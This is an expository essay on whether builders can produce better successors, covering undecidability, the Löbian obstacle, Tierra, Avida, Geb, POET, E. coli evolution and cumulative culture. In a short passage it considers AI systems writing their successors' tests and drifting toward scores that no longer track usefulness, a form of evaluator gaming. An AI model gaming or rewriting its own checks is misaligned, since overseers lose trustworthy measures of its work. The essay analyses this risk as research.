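Even with perfect axioms, no procedure can correctly decide for every proposed successor whether it is an improvement. The proof uses Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. For any program q, one can write a successor that first runs q and, once q stops, performs better than the present system. If q never stops, this successor does nothing useful. It is therefore an improvement exactly when q stops, so a general test for improvement would also decide whether any program stops. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this result for the self-simulating programs in their scheme.

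This limit applies equally to weak builders, the best human engineers and a superintelligence, so it gives no reason to think a builder must be above human level. It is also narrower than it seems, because a builder can refuse any successor it finds hard to assess. And if "better" means solving more of 1,000 given problems within a minute each, running both programs is enough to show which is better. Schmidhuber makes the related point that undecidability results about infinitely many cases matter little to a machine that will face only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

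Zhang and colleagues find that developers have replaced proof with benchmarks and statistical estimates, even in projects named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent. Machine learning engineers have routinely adopted changes that they have tested but cannot prove to be improvements. This counts against Schmidhuber's argument that unprovable improvements should not trouble anyone because humans could not do much with them either.

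Smaller improvements take more testing to confirm. Suppose a system solves half of all tasks of some kind and its successor solves 51%. For the difference to be twice its standard error, each system has to attempt about 20,000 separate tasks. A ten-point gain needs only about 200. A builder that reaches the same ten points in one-point steps, and confirms every step to this standard, needs about 1,000 times as much testing. Below-human builders are likely to find smaller improvements and so need more testing, though giving a system and its successor the same tasks can reduce the amount.

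A benchmark score also covers less than Schmidhuber's proof would, because it measures only the present version, while his target statement includes all the later rewrites that a change makes possible. A version can score higher than another and still produce worse successors. The Huxley Gödel Machine, a project that Zhang and colleagues describe, therefore tries to estimate how productive a version's whole line of descendants will be.

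### Trusting a successor that reasons in the same way

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff identified a further difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They imagined an agent that acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action serves its goal. ("Agent" here means any decision-maker, not a language model with tools.) It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. The parent cannot foresee every action of a more capable successor, so it has to reason in general terms:

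1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is good.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be good.

The parent cannot prove step 2. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then T also proves S. If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it would prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 is true", and by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own reliability, and the parent cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

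The obstacle also affects Gödel machines. Schmidhuber suggests that a machine might easily prove that doubling the speed of part of its proof search is worthwhile. But if finding proofs sooner is valuable only because the rewrites they justify are good, the machine needs step 2 again. His theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine cannot prove.

A stronger formal system can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ add the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈, but after 100 generations the successor has only T₀. The weaker axioms limit which successors each generation can trust, though the successors may still become faster and more skilled.

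Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions in which successors do not have to reason in ever weaker proof systems, but they considered these only a partial answer and left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities. An agent can also trust its successor too much. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, at any time. If it can prove that its successor will press it, it may leave the job to the successor, which reasons in the same way, and no agent ever presses the button.

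*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) made progress by replacing proof with degrees of belief. Its algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. The probabilities behave like prices in a market where no trader using a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. As a result, the algorithm comes to trust its future beliefs. If it learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it comes to give the statement a probability of roughly 90% or more now. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this because this trust doesn't require certainty. However, the guarantees hold only in the long run, the algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and it doesn't determine which successor to build.

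### Which of these results bind real systems

AI companies do not ask a model to prove that its successor is trustworthy before training the successor, so the Löbian obstacle cannot stop a line of improving models. The obstacle matters for safety because it shows how hard it would be to guarantee mathematically that goals will persist over many generations. Tests of a successor's behaviour cover only the situations someone thought to test.

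The Kolmogorov bound hardly constrains these companies either, since their systems constantly take in text, measurements and human feedback. AI research is unusual in that the outcome of a training run follows from the code, the data and the random numbers used, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained model adds almost nothing to them. Researchers still have to pay for the run to find out what it produces, so computing power is the scarce resource for many questions in AI research. But no amount of computation can supply a fact about the physical world that the available data do not contain.

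Because of undecidability, any practical test will sometimes accept a bad change or reject a good one, whoever uses it. How much damage this does depends on the quality of the tests, and Zenil's concern about that still applies after the correction to his mathematics. As AI systems write more of the tests and training signals for their successors, successive systems could score better and better on measures that no longer track anything useful. Under the revised paper's argument, a system may change its own evaluators as long as something it cannot rewrite at the same time still checks them. There is little published evidence on what happens without such a check, since people audited the results in nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed.

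## Artificial evolution in computers and why it stagnates

Artificial evolution uses neither proofs nor human judges. A researcher writes a program that copies itself, introduces random copying errors, and lets the copies compete for a computer's time and memory. Each program builds its own successor without any skill at design. Researchers in artificial life, the study of artificial systems that behave like living ones, have run such experiments since about 1990. The programs often evolved surprising abilities early on, but most of the experiments eventually stopped producing anything fundamentally new.

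### Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, placed a single program of 80 instructions in Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000. The program could only copy itself. It found the markers at its beginning and end, subtracted their positions to get its length, reserved that much free memory, and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then ran as well. Once the memory was 80% full, a "reaper" routine began deleting programs, mostly old ones and those that made many errors. Ray gave the programs no score, so one program was fitter than another only if it left more copies.

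Almost any random change breaks ordinary machine code. Ray therefore designed a language with only 32 instructions, in which a program finds its way around memory by searching for patterns instead of using numbered addresses. Searching by pattern made parasites possible. A single mutation could turn the pattern marking the copying routine into the one marking the end of the program. The mutant then measured its length as 45 instructions and produced offspring without the copying routine. These offspring could still reproduce by running a neighbour's routine, because Tierra let programs read and run each other's code, but not overwrite it.

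The programs evolved several strategies that Ray had not written. Hosts evolved resistance to the parasites, and parasites evolved to overcome it. "Hyper-parasites" took over parasites' processors to copy their own code, which drove the parasites extinct. Later, programs evolved that could reproduce only beside similar neighbours, as did 27-instruction cheats that exploited this cooperation.

Some programs also became shorter and faster. The University of Delaware's magazine *Messenger* reported in 1992 that the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Whether programs shrank depended on how Ray divided the processor's time, and equal shares favoured short programs. When he gave each program time in proportion to its length, lengths stayed in the 80s for 178 million to 1.44 billion executed instructions, then jumped to about 400 to 800 within another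 one or two million. Ray did not see these populations settle at much shorter or longer lengths, though his longest run lasted 2.86 billion instructions. Two populations died out, probably because the programs had become about ten times longer while the error rate per instruction stayed the same, so few offspring were accurate copies.

Ray described the result as open-ended evolution. He argued that most simulations were "dead ended" because their designers fixed the goal in advance, whereas in Tierra the programs became part of each other's environment. But when Russell Standish measured the complexity of Tierra's programs in 2003, he found no growth. Maley observed in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999) that new kinds of program, apart from the first parasites, mostly replaced old ones instead of living on resources that nothing had used before, so kinds did not accumulate.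 Tierra also ran out of room almost at once, as the ancestor and its descendants filled the memory within about 400,000 instructions. By contrast, Maley notes, life on Earth still leaves most of the Sun's energy unused.

### Avida

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) studied how evolution could produce something that needs dozens of parts working together when random errors are the only source of change. It used Avida, another world of self-copying programs, where programs earn extra processor time by performing logic functions on numbers from their environment. The hardest function, EQU ("equals"), compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, NAND, and EQU requires at least five uses of it, coordinated with many other instructions. Performing the simplest functions doubled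 a program's speed, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32.

Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor that could copy itself but performed no logic function. It then ran for the equivalent of about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations. The researchers varied only which functions earned a reward.

| Functions that earned extra time | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
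| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the eight simpler ones | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the bottom row tested an average of 21.5 million different genomes, against 12.2 million in the top row, so too little searching does not explain their failure. But a program that was halfway to EQU gained no advantage from it, so selection did not preserve the half-built parts. The middle row shows that no particular simpler function was necessary. The gap between 46% and 34% could be due to chance.

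Because Avida records every birth, Lenski and colleagues could trace the ancestry of the first program in each population to perform EQU. That program usually differed from its parent by a single mutation, yet removing any one of 17 to 43 instructions, depending on the program, destroyed the function. Nearly all of these instructions were already in place before EQU appeared, many because they served simpler functions.

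Some populations evolved EQU by way of a harmful mutation. In one, the mutation just before EQU appeared had knocked out the NAND function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. In three of the 23 successful populations, the first program to perform EQU depended on a harmful mutation in its immediate parent, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have blocked those routes.

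Avida's list of rewards was finite, so none of this tested open-endedness. The final program in that population performed all nine functions, after which it could gain only by copying itself more efficiently.

### Measuring whether evolution has stopped

Random mutation always produces something new, so novelty alone is a poor sign of progress. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, proposed measuring novelty that lasts. They first choose a component to track, such as a genotype or a family of species. If aᵢ(t) is the age of component i at time t, and D(t) is the number of components then in existence (the diversity), the mean activity is

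(a₁(t) + a₂(t) + ...) / D(t).

Another statistic, new activity, is the sum of the ages of only the components that have just lasted long enough to suggest they are useful, again divided by D(t).

The threshold for "long enough" comes from a control simulation called the neutral shadow. It copies the timing of every birth and death in the real simulation but chooses at random which individuals reproduce and which die. Components in the shadow survive only by luck, so a component in the real simulation that lasts longer than they usually do is probably benefiting from selection.

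| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive evolution | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Neutral shadows |
| 2: bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo, with suitable settings |
| 3: unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

Echo is a simulation by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. Bedau and colleagues varied its mutation rate and two other settings across their whole workable range and never saw class 3. Two fossil data sets, covering 7,111 families of organisms and 3,358 families of marine animals, did fall into class 3. Bedau and colleagues suspected that every other artificial system of the time would also fail to reach class 3, but they tested only Echo in that paper.

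The comparison has weaknesses. Palaeontologists have more fossils from recent periods than from ancient ones, which exaggerates the growth of diversity, and the fossil record has no neutral shadow. The classification also counts a quantity as "unbounded" only if it keeps growing at least in proportion to time, so Class 2 mixes systems that have truly plateaued with systems whose gains shrink but still add up without limit.

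### Geb and the dispute over the test

Alastair Channon's Geb was the first artificial system to pass the test. *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (Channon, 2006) describes its world as a 20-by-20 grid with at most one agent in each square. Each agent is controlled by a small neural network, which grows according to rules in the agent's genome and takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. Agents can move forward, turn left or right, mate with the agent in front or kill it. As in Tierra, there is no score, and all selection comes from what the agents do to each other.

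Channon tracked active genes instead of whole genotypes. The diversity of these genes could not grow forever in such a small world, but their mean activity kept rising while new useful genes kept appearing. Bedau and colleagues had acknowledged this pattern as another form of unbounded evolution, but had never observed it.

After Geb passed, Channon looked for faults in the test. The shadow population drifts away from the real one and becomes a poor control. Also, when diversity is bounded, a single gene that survives forever is enough to raise the mean without limit. He therefore reset the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 time steps, measured each gene against the shadow separately, and used the median as well as the mean. Geb passed again, although in three of the 20 new runs the population effectively died out, and in two more the only surviving species stopped reproducing.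 Channon blamed the small population for these failures.

Maley challenged the test by building very simple models to pass it. In one, "parasites" with 32-bit genomes spread across a grid of fixed "hosts" and did better the more closely their bits matched the host's. Maley concluded that this model met the standard for unbounded evolution, found the result "underwhelming", and inferred that open-ended evolution must involve more than the test measures. Channon rejected the claim because the model showed less new activity than its shadow and Maley had examined only its early growth. Maley's worry also applies to Geb, whether or not that model passes the test. Geb's statistics show that useful genes keep accumulating, but they don't show that the agents keep learning to do new things. Observers have reported agents that follow, flee and mimic each other, though Channon concedes that identifying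 new behaviours as they emerge becomes impossible in practice.

Under a newer definition, from Edward Hughes and colleagues' *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), a system is open-ended if the things it produces are both novel and learnable to a given observer. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items.

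- Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at t, the errors keep growing. For every later item T there is a still later item T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnability means that studying more of the sequence helps. For every t before T there is a t′ between them with L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

An endless series of coin tosses fails on both counts, because the observer's error never changes. A looped film becomes predictable, so it fails on novelty. A human observer who cannot tell what Geb's agents are doing may learn little from watching them, so Geb could pass Bedau's test but fail this one.

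Hughes and colleagues point out that whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer and on how much that observer can learn. A system stops being open-ended for people once they can no longer follow it, even if it continues to improve. They also note that a system could produce novel and learnable things forever while ignoring whole areas that somebody cares about.

### Competing explanations of stagnation

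Ray blamed stagnation on fixed goals, and Avida's finite list of rewards shows how such goals can limit progress. But Tierra had no fixed goal and still eventually produced little that was new, so removing the goal is not enough to prevent stagnation.

An unchanging environment is another candidate. Apart from the programs themselves, Tierra consisted of uniform memory and evenly distributed processor time. If newcomers do not create new ways to make a living, the number of ways stays the same. Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley built this idea into a 2014 proposal of four conditions for open-ended evolution:

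- Individuals must meet some non-trivial minimum standard before they can reproduce.
- New individuals must create new ways of meeting that standard.
- Individuals must decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
- There must be no limit in principle to how large and complex individuals can become.

Soros and Stanley tested the proposal in a simulated world, Chromaria, whose creatures can reproduce only after settling in a place that matches their own colours. A creature that settles becomes part of the landscape, and its colours give later creatures something new to match. When they removed one of the four conditions, evolution produced far less novelty. This suggests that the condition mattered in Chromaria, but not that other worlds need it or that the four conditions together would be enough.

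POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley presented in 2019, deliberately evolves the environment. It pairs simulated two-legged walkers with obstacle courses of gaps, stumps and rough ground. The program mutates the courses and keeps a new one only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It trains each walker on its own course and regularly tries it on others, in case it does better than the walkers trained there. One walker had learned an awkward kneeling gait on flat ground. A copy moved to a course with stumps had to learn to stand up, and it outperformed the original when it returned to the flat course. POET eventually solved courses that the same training method could not solve from scratch.

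POET also shows the effect of a limited encoding, a way of describing individuals or environments that leaves some possibilities out. The original version described each course by a few numbers, such as the height of the stumps and the width of the gaps, and in long runs it produced fewer and fewer courses that were both new and solvable. In 2020 its developers replaced those numbers with small neural networks that could draw terrain of almost any shape. The improved version was still steadily adding new solved courses when the experiment ended. Ecolab, a simulated ecosystem, has a similar limitation. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* traces Ecolab's bounded diversity to its mutation rule, which does not change how densely species are connected.

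The remaining explanation is that the experiments were too small. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020) cites growing evidence that artificial-life systems are at least partly limited by computing power. Channon (2019) provides the clearest measurements in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*. For each population, he recorded the highest number of different genes that contributed to any one agent's neural network. He then enlarged the world, which allows a bigger population, and raised the limit on neurons per agent.

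Raising either limit alone helped only at first. When Channon raised both together, complexity kept increasing, but only with the logarithm of scale. Each doubling of both the world's length and the neuron limit added about the same number of genes. Ten doublings would require about a thousand times as many neurons per agent and a million times as many agents. The pattern is based on no more than four world sizes, so it may not continue. Channon expects that evolving anything as complex as living organisms in a feasible time will almost certainly require faster growth.

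These explanations can all be right, because each limit may matter only once the others are removed. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* combines most of them in a list of five requirements: individuals that reproduce robustly, a medium that allows practically unlimited variety, the ability to have more complex offspring, mutations that often lead from one workable design to another, and something that keeps driving evolution. Only the third is von Neumann's threshold. Tierra and Avida were both above it, since Tierra's programs could lengthen tenfold and Avida's acquired nine functions, but progress still stopped in both.

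### Language models as mutators and judges

Most blind mutations are wasted, so researchers have begun to replace them with language models, which can propose sensible changes. *Digital Red Queen*, a January 2026 paper by Akarsh Kumar and colleagues, does this in Core War, a 1980s programming game in which programs try to crash each other in a shared memory. Ray had written in 1991 that Core War programs were unlikely to be able to evolve. In the 2026 experiments, a language model wrote and revised programs to beat all the previous champions, and each winner joined the list of opponents for the next round. Over many rounds, the programs became better at defeating human-written opponents that were not used in the process. But separate runs also grew more alike in behaviour. This progress was useful but not open-ended, because the programs were converging on a good general strategy.

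Models can also be used to judge novelty. Hughes and colleagues suggest asking a language model whether an output is new and learnable, an approach the 2023 project OMNI had already argued for. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues used a model trained on images and text to search automatically through artificial worlds. By scoring how much a world's appearance kept changing in ways the model could recognise, they found cellular automata that stayed novel for longer than the Game of Life. Such a model can examine far more worlds than a person could, but it rewards only what looks new to it, and evolution may exploit its blind spots.

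In 2023, *Towards Large-Scale Simulations of Open-Ended Evolution in Continuous Cellular Automata* still called open-endedness a "grand challenge" and a "hypothetical ability". Better mutation and automatic judging address two causes of stagnation, but neither the Core War experiments nor the automated search demonstrated endless novelty.

### What carries over to AI that builds AI

Avida provides the cleanest evidence that progress can plateau for reasons other than the builder's ability. The ancestor, mutation rates and run length were the same in every condition, but changing the rewards reduced the success rate from 46% to zero. So when a line of AI systems stops improving, the cause may be a test that gives no credit for partial progress, or one that the systems have already exhausted. Researchers can check for this by changing the test or the tasks while keeping the builder the same.

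In the same experiment, Lenski and colleagues wrote a 19-instruction program by hand that performs EQU, though it cannot copy itself. They needed no reward for the intermediate steps because they understood the goal and could plan. A language model that can program has some of the same advantage over random mutation, so Avida's result of zero out of 50 is weak evidence of how such a model would do on an all-or-nothing test. But no amount of skill would have earned a program more than the nine rewards on offer, because the evaluator set that limit.

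AI developers are also less free than Ray was to remove the ceiling by dropping fixed goals. Tierra's programs became better only at surviving in Tierra. Ray quotes the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices which evolve their own criteria would not serve human purposes, because those criteria might diverge from people's. A company that wants better AI researchers has to keep selecting for research ability and finding harder tasks that still measure it.

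The other large difference is how much computing each test takes. Each Avida population could try more than ten million genomes because testing one took very little computing. Nobody can train ten million large language models to see which is best. When each test requires a full training run, the builder has to make far better guesses than mutation does, and progress can stop because the builder isn't competent enough, even if the evaluator is sound.

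## What biological evolution and human culture show

Simulated evolution has stalled repeatedly, but biological evolution led from single cells to human beings, and human culture then produced technology that no individual could have invented. Natural selection has no understanding, yet it produced human beings, which confirms von Neumann's conclusion that a builder does not have to match what it builds.

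Writers on AI have mostly used this existence argument to support a different conclusion, that human engineers can build human-level AI. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to flight, which birds, bats and insects achieved long before people did. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) examines what the argument leaves out, mainly how much computation it would take to repeat evolution and whether evolution produced human intelligence only by luck. Both concerns apply equally to below-human builders.

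### The cost of building without understanding

Evolution took about four billion years to produce people, and Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. They also estimate the computing power needed to repeat the part of evolution that matters for intelligence. They count only neurons, because engineers would not have to reinvent the cell. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons.

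A simple simulation of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To simulate 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would need 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, depending on the level of detail. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed 10¹⁶, and a century of growth at the rate they assumed would only just reach the bottom of the range.

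An engineer could avoid much of the work evolution did. Natural selection keeps retesting mutations that have always been lethal, and much of it acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether a cleverer search would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Reducing 10³⁷ by 25 orders of magnitude would put the task within reach of a laptop, while reducing it by five would leave the task beyond any computer. Evolution shows that a builder with no competence can succeed, but nobody knows how quickly a little competence would reduce the computation needed.

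### Whether Earth was lucky

Human existence alone cannot show whether evolution commonly produces intelligence, because of an observation selection effect. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, everyone who wondered about the odds would live on a planet where it had. Human existence does prove that a mindless process can produce intelligence, but a developer would also want to know whether a similar process is likely to work again.

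Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the effect. In one example, a coin toss decides whether ten people exist (heads) or a thousand (tails), and you know only that you are one of them. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as a random member of whichever group exists, so heads and tails remain equally likely. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you also favour hypotheses with more observers, which makes tails 100 times as likely as heads. Applied to evolution, this second assumption makes it almost impossible to believe that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, because far more observers would exist if it evolved easily. Shulman and Bostrom note that almost no contrary evidence could overturn this conclusion, which some people find objectionable.

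Those who reject the second assumption need evidence undistorted by the selection effect, such as the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses, crows and elephants. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses independently evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Human observers would exist whether or not these other animals had become intelligent, so their intelligence is unbiased evidence that evolution can get from simple nervous systems to clever animals without extraordinary luck. This evidence does not cover the origin of nervous systems, because all these animals share it, or the last stretch to human intelligence, which only one lineage completed. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (2021) describes the view of the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who thinks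 that even human-like intelligence was probable.

The timing of human evolution provides more evidence. If intelligence requires n very unlikely steps in a fixed order, the chance of completing them all within time t is proportional to tⁿ. Humans appeared with roughly a fifth of Earth's habitable period left. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that with seven such steps, only 21% of the planets that produce intelligence would do so this early. With 100 steps, the same formula gives fewer than one in a billion. Human intelligence may therefore have required a few very unlikely steps, but not hundreds. The model also implies that at most one such step has occurred since the human and chimpanzee lineages separated about six million years ago.

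### Bacteria that improve ever more slowly

The biologist Richard Lenski, who also worked on the Avida experiments, has come closest to rerunning the history of life. In 1988 he started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, and the bacteria multiply for about 6.6 generations. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and later thaw them to compete in a shared flask. Relative fitness is the ratio of the competitors' growth rates. The experiment has reached 82,000 generations (Michigan State University, 2025).

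In 2013, Michael Wiser and colleagues fitted two curves to fitness over the first 50,000 generations, where w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations:

- Hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4,431)
- Power law: w = (1 + 0.00515t)^0.095

The hyperbola has a ceiling at 1.7007, while the power law has none. The power law fitted the data better, and when the team fitted both models to only the first 20,000 generations, it predicted the later ones accurately, whereas the hyperbola predicted too little improvement. In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015), Lenski, Wiser and colleagues then extended the test to 60,000 generations with more than 1,100 new competitions, using the nine populations they could still measure in the standard way.

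| Generations | Gain predicted by hyperbola | Gain predicted by power law | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Whole period | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

This is the best experimental evidence that improvement can slow for a very long time without reaching a plateau. But growth along this power law is far from explosive. Each tenfold increase in the number of generations multiplies fitness by only about 1.24, so the curve would reach 2.25 after a million generations, or about 400 years of daily transfers. No finite experiment can prove that the gains will never end.

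Wiser's team attributed the slowing to two effects: a helpful mutation helps less in a bacterium that is already fit, and lineages with different helpful mutations compete, so some mutations are lost. But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve does little to distinguish between explanations.

"Fitness" here also has a narrow meaning. Kokko (2021), in *The stagnation paradox*, points out that evolved bacteria outnumber their ancestors when the two compete, but produce fewer cells than the ancestors when each grows alone. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, recalculated fitness per daily cycle instead of per generation. This did not change the long-term trend of continuing improvement, but it changed how the populations ranked at almost every point in time.

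### The citrate breakthrough

The flasks also contain citrate, with about twelve citrate molecules for every glucose molecule, but *E. coli* normally cannot feed on it when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved a weak ability to do so, when a duplicated stretch of DNA switched on an existing gene. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* reports that stronger citrate users had evolved by generation 33,000 and that the population grew several-fold. No other population has evolved the ability in about 20 more years, according to *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025).

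Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, investigated why citrate use took so long to evolve by inserting the crucial genetic change into bacteria from earlier in that population's history. It gave the original ancestor an advantage of perhaps 1%, but it harmed 11 of 23 later strains, cutting fitness by more than 20% in five of them. Early in the experiment, mutations that improved growth on glucose brought bigger gains, so their carriers would have driven weak citrate users extinct. Citrate use could take hold only after further mutations had removed the harm and progress on glucose had slowed, which shows that a period of small gains can come just before a large one.

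A different environment can greatly shorten the wait. In 2016, a team that included Minnich and Hovde grew *E. coli* with citrate as its main food, and bacteria that could use citrate evolved in as few as 12 generations. The mutations were still random, but the researchers had chosen conditions in which even a weak ability to use citrate was a large advantage.

### The ratchet of human culture

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared human culture to a ratchet. People copy a technique well enough to preserve it, someone improves it, and the next generation starts from the improved version. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) calls this capacity arguably the most distinctive feature of human intelligence.

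Other apes have traditions, such as cracking nuts with stones, but few that clearly build on earlier ones. In 2012, Lewis Dean and colleagues gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and young children a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the one before and gave a better reward. After 30 hours, one of the 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. The children had only two and a half hours, but in five of their eight groups at least two children reached it. The children taught and imitated each other and shared rewards, which the chimpanzees hardly did.

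That result suggests that apes are poor at copying and cooperating, but they can copy some things they fail to invent. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues reported in 2024 that, over three months, none of 66 chimpanzees worked out how to operate a food dispenser. After the researchers trained a few to use it, 14 others learned how.

François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud give individual intelligence a larger role, arguing that technology accumulates because people can reason about how physical objects work. A 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues counts against a strong version of this view. People in chains of five took turns adjusting weights on a wheel to make it roll faster down a track, and each person saw the previous one's last two attempts. The wheels got faster along the chain, but later participants understood no better than earlier ones why their wheels were fast.

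### How many learners a skill needs

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) proposed that the threshold depends on the number of people who learn from each other. In his model, N people try to copy whoever is most skilled. Most end up less skilled than that person, and the most common result falls short by α. Results vary by β, so a few people surpass the person they copy through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them.

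With the bell-like distribution that Henrich chose, the best of N people is on average β ln N better than the group's mean. The average copier falls α − 0.577β short of that best person. The mean skill therefore changes each generation by

β ln N − (α − 0.577β),

which is positive only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). A skill with α/β = 7 needs about 620 learners, while one with α/β = 8 needs about 1,670. Below the critical number, the skill decays, even though every learner is as intelligent as before.

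Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians made about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of those and hundreds more. At one site, the ratio of stone to bone tools rose from 3:1 to 15:1 over 3,000 years, and then the bone tools disappeared. Stone tools, which are easier to copy, improved somewhat over the same period. Henrich very roughly estimated the number of learners at 800, enough for the first skill in the example above but too few for the second.

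Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected in 2016 that population size stops mattering if people learn only from their parents or copy the majority. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the threshold stays the same if people learn mostly from their parents and only sometimes from the most skilled. They also cited evidence that people in small societies seek out successful hunters and healers. Some archaeologists think that Tasmanians gave up tools that were no longer worth making in their climate. Henrich answered that the people of Tierra del Fuego kept bone tools, nets and sewn clothing in a similar or harsher climate.

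Comparisons between societies conflict. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits across 40 farming and herding groups. But Collard's studies of other societies found no such link, and he was one of the 2016 critics. Henrich and colleagues reply that the relevant number is how many people share information, which a census does not measure. They are probably right, but their reply makes the theory harder to refute. Population size seems to influence cumulative culture but not fully explain it.

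### Are humans near the minimum?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and fill that role because they got there first. Culture changes much faster than genes, so the first species intelligent enough to start a civilisation would build one before it evolved to be much more intelligent.

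The dates don't fit this well. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. If civilisation had been waiting only for enough intelligence, it should have appeared sooner. Climate, population or a lack of accumulated knowledge may have delayed it, in which case humans could have been well above the minimum intelligence it required. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault found in 2024 that by about 600,000 years ago, stone tools had become too complex to explain without cumulative culture. That was before *Homo sapiens* existed, so cumulative culture, at least, seems to have started with less capable minds than ours.

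Henrich's formula also casts doubt on a single minimum, because a larger population can make up for worse copying. But the necessary population grows quickly, multiplying by 2.7 with each increase of 1 in α/β. A species that stalled no matter how many of its members shared what they knew would be better evidence for Bostrom's view. Even if he is right, the minimum for AI could be lower, because AI systems start out inside an existing civilisation.

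### How AI development compares

AI developers can copy code and weights exactly and restore the best version whenever a change fails. Neither bacteria nor people passing on skills had this protection. The loss that Henrich called α therefore need not occur, and a line of AI systems does not need hundreds of learners just to avoid getting worse.

If the results of AI experiments vary as skills do in Henrich's model, the best of N attempts beats the average by β ln N, where β measures how much the attempts vary. Raising the number of agents from a thousand to a million then only doubles the advantage, and doubling the variation has the same effect. Copies of one model tend to have similar ideas, so a million of them may achieve no more than a much smaller number of independent researchers. The formula also assumes that someone can reliably identify the best result. People can judge a hunter's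 catch quickly, but they may need months to find out whether a promising research direction works.

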